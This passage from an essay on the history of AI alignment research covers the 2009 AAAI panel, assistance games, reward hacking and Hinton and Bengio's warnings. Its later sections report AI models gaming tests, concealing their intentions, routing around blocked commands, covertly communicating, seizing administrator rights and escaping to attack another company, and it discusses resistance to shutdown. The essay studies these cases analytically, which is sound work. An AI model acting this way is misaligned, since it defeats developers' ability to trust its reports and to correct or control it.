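These were separate technical problems, and the researchers could work on them without a view about the future of humanity. In 2008 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) asked a panel of 25 people to form such a view. Eric Horvitz, the association's president, and Bart Selman of Cornell University chaired the panel. Its members included Tom Mitchell, Barbara Grosz, Sebastian Thrun, Margaret Boden, Etzioni and Ng. Most of them met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had discussed the risks of recombinant DNA in 1975.

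The panel knew the outside arguments, since AAAI's description of its task mentioned Good's intelligence explosion, Vinge's singularity and Asimov's laws, and asked for a response to fears that people would lose control of intelligent machines. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a singularity and any large-scale loss of control. The panel suggested telling the public that such radical outcomes were unlikely. Horvitz and Selman also noted that genetics was moving fast in 1975, whereas AI researchers openly found their own field's progress somewhat disappointing.

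The panel's practical recommendations were less dismissive. It wanted more research on how to understand and verify what complex systems might do, and some members wanted a better definition of an intelligence explosion so that people could study how likely it was. Other proposals concerned machines that explain their reasoning, smooth transfers of control between machines and people, privacy, legal liability, and criminals or governments that might use AI to make more capable malware.

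This is especially informative because Etzioni and Ng were members. Etzioni had written about agents that do damage while obeying orders, and Ng had helped explain why a machine trained with rewards can do the wrong thing. The interim report does not record individual opinions, but both men later publicly opposed alarm about superintelligence, so their work on small failures evidently did not lead them to expect a catastrophic one. In 2015 Ng compared such alarm to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

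In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about five years later, Selman recalled that the warnings had come from outside AI and had seemed alarmist. By then many of his colleagues had changed their minds, mainly, he said, because with deep learning machines were at last beginning to see and hear, which many AI researchers had not anticipated. So progress in AI changed some opinions that arguments from outside had not. Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, also traced the long-running project of that name back to the panel.

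### Assistance games

Selman's slides recommend safeguards under the heading "Friendly AI by design", followed by Russell's name. By 2014 an established AI researcher was using Yudkowsky's term for an idea he attributed to one of his own colleagues, and from about this time the two traditions are hard to separate.

In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues at Berkeley described a game, now usually called an assistance game, in which a person and a robot share a reward but only the person knows what it is. The robot has to learn it from what the person does. They also analyzed whether such a robot would let the person switch it off.

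Suppose the robot estimates that a certain action has a 70 percent chance of being worth 10 points to the person and a 30 percent chance of being worth −20. If it acts without asking, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 point. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it proposes the action and leaves its off switch alone, a person who knows what she wants will allow a good action and stop a bad one, so the expected value is 0.7 × 10 = 7 points. The robot therefore has a reason to let her decide, without the special bonus that Armstrong had proposed for being switched off.

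The robot's reason to defer depends on its own uncertainty and on the person's judgment. If she makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, deferring to her is worth 7 − 13*e* points, which falls below 1 once *e* exceeds 6/13, or about 46 percent. A robot that is sure the action is good gains nothing by asking. In 2018 Ryan Carey showed that a robot with a mistaken model of the possible rewards may also ignore an order to shut down. Amodei and colleagues thought practical systems of this kind were still a long way off.

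The mathematics of assistance games comes directly from inverse reinforcement learning, and the robot is still the rational agent of Russell's textbook, with someone else's utility in place of its own. But the 2009 edition of that textbook already discussed Yudkowsky's ideas about friendly AI, and in 2016 Open Philanthropy gave about $5.5 million to start Russell's research centre at Berkeley. The method is therefore independent, but the motive and money came partly from the founders' side.

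### Five problems for a cleaning robot

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* did more than any other paper to make the subject respectable in machine learning. Six researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley wrote it, and they illustrated each of their five problems with a robot that cleans an office.

| Problem | What the robot might do | Main earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Knock over a vase because it is in the way | Little, including Armstrong's essay on reduced impact |
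| Reward hacking | Close its eyes so that it sees no mess | Theory of agents that tamper with their reward; feedback loops in online advertising |
| Scalable oversight | Throw out someone's phone because nobody can check every decision | Learning from partly labelled data; an essay by Christiano |
| Safe exploration | Put a wet mop in an electrical socket | A large literature in reinforcement learning |
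| Distributional shift | Use harsh factory cleaners in an office | A large literature in statistics and machine learning |

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei and colleagues wrote that people can discuss accidents without invoking superintelligence, and that invoking it could lead to imprecise speculation. They proposed experiments that a student could run, such as training a system that sees its reward in only 10 percent of episodes. Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, introduced the paper as a way to ground the debate in real machine learning research.

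Amodei and colleagues went further than Weld and Etzioni on side effects. Weld and Etzioni could compare the world with its initial state because they assumed that only the agent changed anything. In an office where people work, a robot that tries to keep everything as it was will interfere with them. Amodei and colleagues suggested comparing the result with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing. Even this comparison fails if the robot is already carrying a heavy box, since suddenly doing nothing means dropping it.

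They cited Weld and Etzioni's call for work on safety, made more than twenty years earlier, but their 170 references include neither the bicycle example nor the shaping theorem. On agents that tamper with their own reward, they relied partly on researchers close to the founders. They also reused Soares and Fallenstein's example of the evolved radio, but treated it as one case of a general engineering problem that called for more experiments.

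*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* also had ties to both communities. Christiano, one of its six authors, had worked on agent foundations and had a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks. Karnofsky (2016), in a post with the same title, called four of the six "friends and technical advisors" of Open Philanthropy. The paper thanks Norvig and Jeff Dean of Google alongside Jessica Taylor and Marcello Herreshoff, who had both worked on MIRI's problems. It therefore cannot count as an independent discovery of the problem, but it shows that people who knew the founders' arguments could restate much of the problem without the founders' assumptions.

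The restatement soon led to tests. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, two standard learning algorithms mostly learned to maximize the reward they could see, but failed the tests in which that reward differed from what the designers intended. This was expected, because neither algorithm was designed to handle the difference.

### What peer-reviewed papers call safety

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh surveyed a much wider literature in *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025). On 1 November 2023 they searched two large databases of mainly peer-reviewed research for papers on AI that used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". They added others by following citations from 11 influential papers. They kept 383 of the 2,783 candidates and sorted them by the risk each addressed.

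The largest group was about noise and outliers, such as wrongly labelled data or corrupted images. The others, from most to least common, were lack of monitoring, misspecified systems, lack of control, unsafe exploration, adversarial attacks, changing data and undesirable behaviour. The last category contained many of the founders' subjects, including agents that modify themselves, tamper with their reward or resist correction, and a few papers on superintelligence. A few related ideas, such as an optimizer that creates another optimizer, appeared under lack of control.

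Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety continues the older engineering tradition of making aircraft, medicines and power stations safe, and that treating it as a response to existential risk excludes many of the people who work on it. Their evidence shows that a large body of safety research doesn't depend on the founding framing. It is weaker evidence about how much work the founders inspired because, as they acknowledge, they left out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum and included preprints only when citations led to them. Their search term "robust" also brings in a lot of ordinary statistics.

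Not all of this "safety" research is relevant to alignment. A classifier that copes with mislabelled photographs is more reliable, but its developers know the right answers and can check its output against them. The alignment problem includes systems whose work people cannot check, and few of the survey's categories involve that difficulty.

### What has an independent origin and what does not

The ideas of misstated objectives, harmful side effects and failure under new conditions clearly originated outside the founders' circle. People with different training from Yudkowsky and Bostrom, and different reasons for caring, found these problems repeatedly. Learning a goal from human behaviour also came from outside the circle, although Russell later gave it a new purpose. Scalable oversight is a mixed case. Researchers had long tried to learn from a few expensive labels, but Christiano connected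 this with systems that people might be unable to judge.

Researchers in the control group said almost nothing about an AI that resists being switched off, pretends to be harmless until it is strong enough, or seizes resources to protect its goal. When Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle went in circles, they changed the reward and ran the program again. The founders, like Wiener, asked what would happen if people could not try again, in which case a bug could be catastrophic. The mainstream papers on reward and side effects did not cover this case.

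Researchers may have left out resistance to correction only because of the systems they had at the time. A simulated cyclist could not stop its designers from editing its reward, so they had no reason to study resistance. Language models that sabotage a tool or threaten an executive would have given them a reason. But the founders' ideas had spread through machine learning before any such model existed, so the record cannot show whether researchers with such models would have worked out the rest of the problem by themselves.

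## How a field founded from machine learning might have framed the problem

We can imagine that machine learning researchers had founded the field of alignment research, and check whether each step in that story was possible at the time. We can't rerun history to test the story itself.

### Rules for imagining another history

Lebow (2000), in *What's So Different About a Counterfactual?*, asks people who write counterfactuals to change as little as possible and to work out everything else the change would affect. Suppose Richard Nixon had won the 1960 presidential election. He might have bombed the Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, whereas John F. Kennedy chose a blockade. But Nixon would probably also have sent American forces to rescue the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961. If they had overthrown Fidel Castro, the Soviet Union would have had no communist Cuba to put missiles in.

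Long stories are also improbable. If a story needs five steps and each has a 50 percent chance, the whole has about a 3 percent chance. Even if every step happens, history may return to its old course. Lebow mentions two historians who think that the Spanish Armada could have landed an army and conquered England in 1588, but that the English would soon have thrown off Spanish rule.

Lebow doubts that anyone can change one cause and hold everything else fixed. Virmajoki (2024), in *On the Function and Nature of Historical Counterfactuals*, finds the change itself less of a problem, because a historian can stipulate it. We can suppose, for example, that clouds hid the stars during the eclipse of 1919, when Arthur Eddington measured how far the sun's gravity bends starlight. Working out what would have happened next is harder. Each step relies on a general claim about how people or institutions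 behave, and the historian should state these claims so that others can dispute them.

The history of genetics provides an unusually good case. In 1900 biologists rediscovered Gregor Mendel's experiments on peas. The Oxford zoologist W. F. R. Weldon objected that real peas are not simply green or yellow, and that the effect of an inherited factor depends on its surroundings. He died in 1906 with his book on inheritance unfinished, and Mendel's followers built the new science without him. Radick (2016), in *Experimenting with the scientific past*, asks whether biology could have followed Weldon, and reports an experiment in teaching genetics his way. Students who took the course came to believe less in genetic determinism, although the groups were small and not strictly comparable. Weldon's case is promising because he left a developed rival theory, whereas machine learning in the 2000s had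 useful separate results on alignment that nobody had put together.

The way a question is asked can also bias the answer. Lebow and the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked experts when a peaceful end to the Cuban missile crisis became inevitable, and when every more violent outcome became impossible. The two questions are logically equivalent, but the experts judged the outcome more contingent when they thought about the alternatives. Anyone who spends a long time imagining a different alignment field should expect the same effect.

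The smallest realistic change is to suppose that a few members of the AAAI panel that met at Asilomar in February 2009 had started a small group to study why trained systems do things their designers did not intend. The computers, methods and career incentives of 2009 stay the same. To keep the chain of events short, we claim only that experiments on alignment would have begun several years earlier and that the field would have taken its vocabulary from the training of AI systems. The scenario fails if researchers could not have made a career of this work, or if they could not have learned anything about later systems from those of 2009. It also fails as a scenario about *alignment* if the group would never have considered an AI that resists correction.

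### Was such a founding feasible?

The panel had suitable members. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists the machine learning researchers Tom Dietterich, David McAllester and Peter Stone, as well as Mitchell and Ng. The panel's brief included policies that might constrain the behavior of autonomous systems. Some of the methods already existed. Ng's work on reward shaping and on inferring rewards was about ten years old. In 2009 Stone and Bradley Knox published a way for a person to teach a program to play Tetris by signalling approval or disapproval, an early method related to RLHF.

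The founders' motive is a bigger difficulty. The panel was sceptical of the larger dangers, and Selman later summarized the mood as favouring careful study with "no high urgency for immediate action". People who think a catastrophe is unlikely have little reason to found a field to prevent it. Imagining mainstream researchers as the founders may therefore remove the reason for founding the field, which is the kind of inconsistency Lebow warns against. The scenario works only if small failures were reason enough, and few people had answered Weld and Etzioni's 1994 call for research on such failures.

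Careers also mattered, because an established researcher has more to lose than a student by taking up a strange subject. That risk does not always deter people. John von Neumann was already a famous mathematician when he and Morgenstern wrote the founding book of game theory. But the incentives against speculative work were strong and long-lasting. Around 2022 Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann submitted a paper that explained the alignment problem in terms of deep learning. The reviewers liked it, but the chair rejected it as too speculative. A group in 2009 would have had to present its subject as reliability and leave out superintelligence, much as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* did in 2016.

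This route was possible by 2009 or 2010. In 2005 it would have required more changes, because no panel had brought these people together and there was less work on learning from human feedback to build on.

Shared tests are probably the most useful thing a small group could have produced. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, appeared in 2009 and became the basis of an annual contest. In 2012 a neural network from Geoffrey Hinton's laboratory in Toronto won by such a wide margin that much of the field turned to deep learning. A contest in which programs had to infer what people wanted, or cope with a flawed reward, might likewise have been in place before neural networks took off. But a large set of everyday moral judgments for testing language models appeared only in 2020.

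Alignment researchers who have debated how such a group would have fared are less hopeful. Much of its early work would have succeeded at first but produced no lasting progress. By 2015 a group committed to the methods of 2010 might have faced ridicule or found it too hard to change direction. Popularity would also have been a danger. Eric Drexler helped to found nanotechnology, but once governments began to fund it generously, researchers in ordinary materials science adopted the name and pushed him out. "AI safety" could similarly have become a new label for making products more accurate.

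The technology of the time was also unsuitable for studying some questions. Many reinforcement learning programs kept a table with a separate value for every situation, so they could not generalize from one situation to another, well or badly. Other programs estimated values from features of a situation and could generalize, but none contained enough information about the world to deceive anyone.

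### A framing that starts from training

The founders began by asking what an ideal agent would want. A field founded from machine learning would more likely have started with a trained system and measured how its behaviour carries over to situations unlike its training.

Let M be the system's measured score in training, V how well it does what its developers want in training, and U how well it does what they want in use, all on the same scale. Then

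U = M − (M − V) − (V − U)

Suppose a program passes the tests on 90 percent of its training tasks, but a careful reviewer finds that it has solved only 75 percent of them. It solves 60 percent of customers' problems. Fifteen points of this 30-point drop come from tests that accept wrong answers, which better tests could fix. The other fifteen come from differences between the training tasks and the customers' problems, which call for more varied training.

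The equation is only bookkeeping, but it shows where the alignment problem gets hard. Separating the two losses requires knowing V. Once a system does work that no reviewer can judge, people can observe M but not V, so a rising score may reflect better work or better exploitation of the tests. In this framing, the concern about AI surpassing people becomes a problem of missing measurements.

Most of the founders' terms have a counterpart that researchers could test.

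| Founders' term | Counterpart based on training | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Final goal: what an agent wants for its own sake | Behaviour that training strengthened | What the system does when two things that always went together in training come apart |
| Orthogonality: almost any intelligence can go with almost any goal | Abilities and conduct can generalize differently | Whether new training data changes conduct but leaves abilities intact |
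| Takeoff: the rise from human level to far beyond it | The trend in performance as computing power, data and research effort grow | How well the trend so far predicts the next system |
| Corrigibility: letting people correct the agent or shut it down | Compliance with interruption and retraining | How often the system stops when told to, including midway through an unfamiliar task |

Takeoff can be restated in machine learning terms with little loss. Orthogonality becomes a narrower, testable claim about which capabilities and goals training can separate. For final goals, the two vocabularies imply different accounts of what exists. A final goal is a single thing that explains all of an agent's choices, whereas training may leave only a collection of habits with no common purpose. This comes close to the irreducible difference that Soler looks for between two sciences.

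Corrigibility loses the most under this framing. A system that obeys 99.9 percent of stop commands looks safe by the measure in the table, but someone who thinks in terms of goals will ask whether the remaining 0.1 percent are the ones that would most interfere with the system's goals. An experimenter could check this, but the idea of checking comes from the founders' framing.

### One cheating agent, described twice

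Automated tests often decide whether a coding agent has succeeded, but an agent can pass them by hard-coding the expected answers, editing the test files or copying a known solution instead of writing a correct program. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), published by MIRI, reproduces figures from METR's 2025 report on such cheating. No wording of the prompt came close to stopping it. The model cheated in 80 percent of attempts with the original prompt. Adding "Please do not cheat" made no difference, and asking it not to reward hack lowered the rate only to 70 percent. When the prompt asked for methods the task's designer had probably intended, the rate was 95 percent. That increase could be luck, since if each figure came from 20 attempts, for example, it would amount to only three more cases.

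In the founders' vocabulary, this agent's goal is a high score. It understands the request not to cheat, but the request matters to it only if it affects the score. We should therefore expect the agent to look for another way to cheat when developers block the first, and to find better ways as it becomes more capable. It may also hide what it is doing. Closing one loophole at a time will not make it safe, so the remedy is to isolate it and stop making it more capable until people know how to give it a different goal.

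In machine learning terms, training strengthened whatever behavior passed the tests, and in some training tasks the easiest way to pass was to exploit the tests. Cheating should therefore vary with a model's training and be more common on tasks that are hard to solve honestly. Asking a model not to cheat will help only if training has made it responsive to such requests. The remedies are to fix the tests, check the model's work in other ways and retrain the model.

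Some evidence better fits the account based on training. Rogero reports Kunvar Thaman's finding that models cheat in qualitatively different ways, and that some models that are honest on standard tasks cheat on harder versions. In 72 percent of the cheating episodes, the model wrote out a reason, often presenting the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. Cheating also did not rise consistently with ability, since more capable models cheated more in some comparisons, with exceptions for certain companies' models, but less in another.

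Cursor, a company that sells coding tools, found that Claude Opus 4.8 Max had looked up the fix in 63 percent of its successes on a benchmark called SWE-bench Pro. When Cursor sealed off the projects' histories and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 percent. The model had looked up the fix for about 55 of every 100 tasks (0.63 × 87.1) but lost only 14 when it no longer could, so it could apparently have solved about three quarters of those 55 by itself. That looks more like a habit of taking the easiest route than a last resort, although an agent that cared only about its score would also have no reason to solve a task when it could look up the fix.

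Other evidence supports the founders' description. When Alibaba's Qwen team blocked certain commands for reaching the code-sharing site GitHub, its agents tried other commands to get around the block. Researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research taught OpenAI's model o3 what people preferred and what the grading program preferred. When these preferences conflicted, o3 tended to follow the grader's, and did so more as training progressed.

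Rogero's report also describes the most serious case. For over two months in 2026, OpenAI's models exploited an internal software system, first to pass messages to one another and later to gain administrator rights. The company noticed only when the system crashed in early July. It withdrew the rights, repaired the flaws and continued training. Within days the models had found another way to communicate. Soon afterwards they broke out onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on their tests.

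Someone who thinks in terms of training can explain this in hindsight. Training on hard tasks rewards a system for trying another route when one fails, and the models may have treated a security barrier as one more obstacle. But people who saw cheating mainly as a fault in the tests would have been unlikely to predict an attack on another company. They would also have been more likely to fix the flaws and continue, as OpenAI did.

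Neither description leads to all the useful remedies. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents problems that were easy to cheat on. It looked for cheating with tests hidden from the agents, a language model judge, and a check for changes to the test files. The hidden tests, machine learning's usual safeguard, improved detection only slightly, while the judge was very good at recognizing clear cases. The judge may have done better because recognizing a cheat requires some idea of what the task was for, which a score on more tests does not provide.

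Anthropic's remedy of giving a model permission to cheat during training came from thinking about generalization. The permission made the model behave better elsewhere, which should not have happened if cheating expressed a fixed goal. However, OpenAI found that a model penalized for writing about cheating in its reasoning could learn to conceal its intentions and still cheat. The field's actual founders would have been less surprised by that result than by Anthropic's.

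### Earlier experiments, and a problem with measurement

A field built on measurement would have had results sooner. DeepMind's *AI Safety Gridworlds* appeared in 2017, but its environments were small grids that a 2005 computer could have run easily. Researchers could have used similar grids to study side effects and flawed rewards ten years earlier, even if they would have learned little about generalization from the programs available then. Such experiments would have required them to state which results would prove them wrong. By contrast, few predictions about any system that existed at the time followed from the argument that a future superintelligence will be a maximizer.

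The framing would also have relied less on one imagined design. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues studied networks trained to find pneumonia in chest X-rays. Such a network could raise its score by recognizing which hospital a scan came from, because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients. It did much worse on scans from unfamiliar hospitals. The network had no goal or plan, so the theory of ideal agents doesn't apply to it. A theory of what systems learn instead of what people intended covers the X-ray network, a coding agent and a chatbot.

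But the cheating agents show a weakness in relying on benchmarks. The field would be studying systems that exploit them, and the more capable those systems were, the less a good score would prove. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7 to 54.0 percent under the stricter conditions. Any comparison with other models on the original score would have mixed skill at solving problems with skill at finding answers. A group that started in 2009 would have had years to get used to trusting its scores before this became a serious problem.

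### Ngo on the two vocabularies

Ngo's more basic objection is that machine learning's concepts had no place for important parts of the problem. In *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology*, he says that an instruction in plain English produced "a kind of type error" in machine learning researchers' thinking. In programming, a type error is the wrong kind of input, such as a word where the program needs a number. For these researchers, an agent could observe the instruction, but its goal had to be a reward function.

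Situational awareness was equally hard to fit in. The standard theory describes a learner that adjusts its behaviour in response to observations and rewards, but it does not cover whether the learner knows it is in training. A system that knows this might behave well only while people are testing it, which would make its test results misleading.

The history partly contradicts Ngo. Weld and Etzioni's planners took orders in 1994, so AI already had the idea of an instruction, even if reinforcement learning mostly lacked it. In 2009, S. R. K. Branavan and colleagues at MIT used reinforcement learning to train a program to carry out Windows troubleshooting instructions written in English. Researchers could also encounter a crude version of deceptive test results without a theory of awareness. Charles Ofria, who studied evolving computer programs, once tried to remove every mutant that copied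 itself faster than its parent by testing each mutant in a separate environment. The programs evolved to recognize the test and stop copying themselves during it. If the alignment field had begun with such cases, researchers might have developed a concept of situational awareness, though they probably wouldn't have expected a system to reason about its developers.

Ngo's criticism of the term "goal misgeneralization" is harder to answer. The term implies that a system has generalized incorrectly, but he thinks "correct" generalization is not well defined. The training data in Langosco's coin game fitted "get the coin" and "run to the right" equally well, and only the designers' intention made one of these correct. A field centered on generalization would therefore still have needed an account of what people intend, and so would have faced the problem the founders started from.

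He gives another example from OpenAI, where Ilya Sutskever, Collin Burns and others studied weak-to-strong generalization. They trained a strong model on a weaker model's answers and measured how far it outperformed the weaker one, as a stand-in for people supervising an AI more capable than themselves. Ngo thinks the project was unpromising because it kept to machine learning's concepts. A commenter on *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* replied that this had seemed to be the purpose, since it let researchers without a background in alignment contribute, but that it had not worked out. If the commenter is right, this was a small, unsuccessful trial of the approach that the counterfactual depends on. However, it was only one project, and it began when the founders' vocabulary already existed.

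Ngo has not always taken this side. In 2022 he told Daniel Filan, in *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, that too little engagement with machine learning had once been the strongest criticism of research on AI risk. He compared MIRI's work on idealized systems to designing a train by studying what happens as it approaches the speed of light. But he already had doubts about proposals from machine learning, many of which seemed to him to move the pressure towards bad behaviour elsewhere. For example, the robot in an assistance game is uncertain about what people want, but Ngo said this leaves out the main question of what signal directs the robot towards people's preferences at all.

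By 2026 he thought alignment researchers should have paid less attention to machine learning's concepts. He still credits machine learning researchers with pushing others to be more precise, and accepts that putting an idea in their terms sometimes helped. One possible example is the work on out-of-context reasoning by Owain Evans, a co-author of the study on insecure code. In out-of-context reasoning, a model uses facts from its training that do not appear in the prompt.

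Machine learning researchers now talk about instructions and situational awareness, and a supporter of the alternative can answer Ngo that sciences often add a concept when a new phenomenon requires it. This would be a good reply for most sciences, but it is weaker for alignment because the field's purpose is partly to recognize a danger before it appears.

Training models to follow instructions brought the two communities closer, but Ngo thinks it did so partly by introducing personas, which fit neither vocabulary. For example, Rogero describes how several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins and gremlins in early 2026. OpenAI traced this to a reward model that was meant to give ChatGPT a "Nerdy" personality but happened to score answers about such creatures more highly. The company then trained new models on some of those answers, which strengthened the habit. The reward explains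 how the habit started, but OpenAI had been trying to specify a character, which is neither a reward function nor a final goal.

Ngo's critics disagree about how much this matters. The commenter who discussed weak-to-strong generalization dismisses research on personas but thinks the more ordinary safety work at AI companies does more good, because much will depend on how well aligned current models are if AI soon starts to improve itself. Another commenter, Bronson Schoen, objects to Ngo's suggestion that Anthropic is only now picking up the idea. He thinks the company's recent work tries to explain the idea to less convinced companies and to test where it stops being useful. A field based on measurement would do roughly the same with a concept that came from elsewhere.

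### Hinton and Bengio

The closest thing to a test may be what leading machine learning researchers said when they came to the subject late. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks, both began warning in 2023 about losing control of AI.

Hinton left Google that May so he could speak freely. He said he used to think AI more capable than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer believed this. One of his reasons came from his own field. Identical copies of a neural network can each learn something different and then share it by exchanging their parameters, which human brains cannot do. But he also argued that an AI with almost any goal will find it useful to gain more control, which is the same idea as instrumental convergence.

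In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues kept the same idea and cited Omohundro and Bostrom for it. They also kept the concern that an AI would seize control of its own reward. For this they relied on an argument by Michael Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne that the best strategy for maximizing reward is to seize control of it and then protect oneself. They gave more attention than the founders had to how training produces unwanted goals. A developer may specify the goal badly, or specify it well and still get a system that learned a different one. A model trained to imitate people may also pick up the human wish for self-preservation.

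Their remedy is a system they call Scientist AI, which would explain the world without pursuing goals. One part would generate theories that could account for the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. People could use the system for research or to check what an AI agent is about to do.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one theory has a 90 percent chance of being right and predicts that an action has a 0.1 percent chance of causing serious harm. A rival theory has a 10 percent chance of being right and puts the risk at 30 percent. The combined risk is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.09 percent. If people tolerate a risk of at most 1 percent, the system blocks the action, but a system that used only the more likely theory would allow it.

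Bengio and colleagues expect more computing power to make such a system safer, because its training has a single best solution, which it approaches as computing power grows. A prediction can also influence events, as an election forecast might. To prevent this, they suggest asking what would happen in a world where the AI did not exist or had no effect. The design still resembles the tool that Karnofsky described in 2012, and somebody could turn it into an agent, as happened with chatbots. Bengio and colleagues know that agency could also emerge, and they propose several safeguards against it.

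None of this shows what Hinton and Bengio would have thought without the founders. Both signed an open letter on beneficial AI in January 2015, and the research agenda attached to it cited Bostrom and MIRI. Hinton discussed the dangers with Bostrom in person the same year. Bengio's co-authors include Mindermann, who had written the deep learning paper with Ngo, and Cohen, who had worked with Hutter on ideal agents. Because these people were connected, their agreement is weak evidence that each would have reached the same idea alone.

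Their choices still show which older ideas two experts with their own methods thought worth keeping. They adopted instrumental convergence and left out the work on formal proof and self-reference. The timing is also informative, because both men had known the arguments for at least eight years and raised the alarm within a few months of each other, after seeing what large language models could do.
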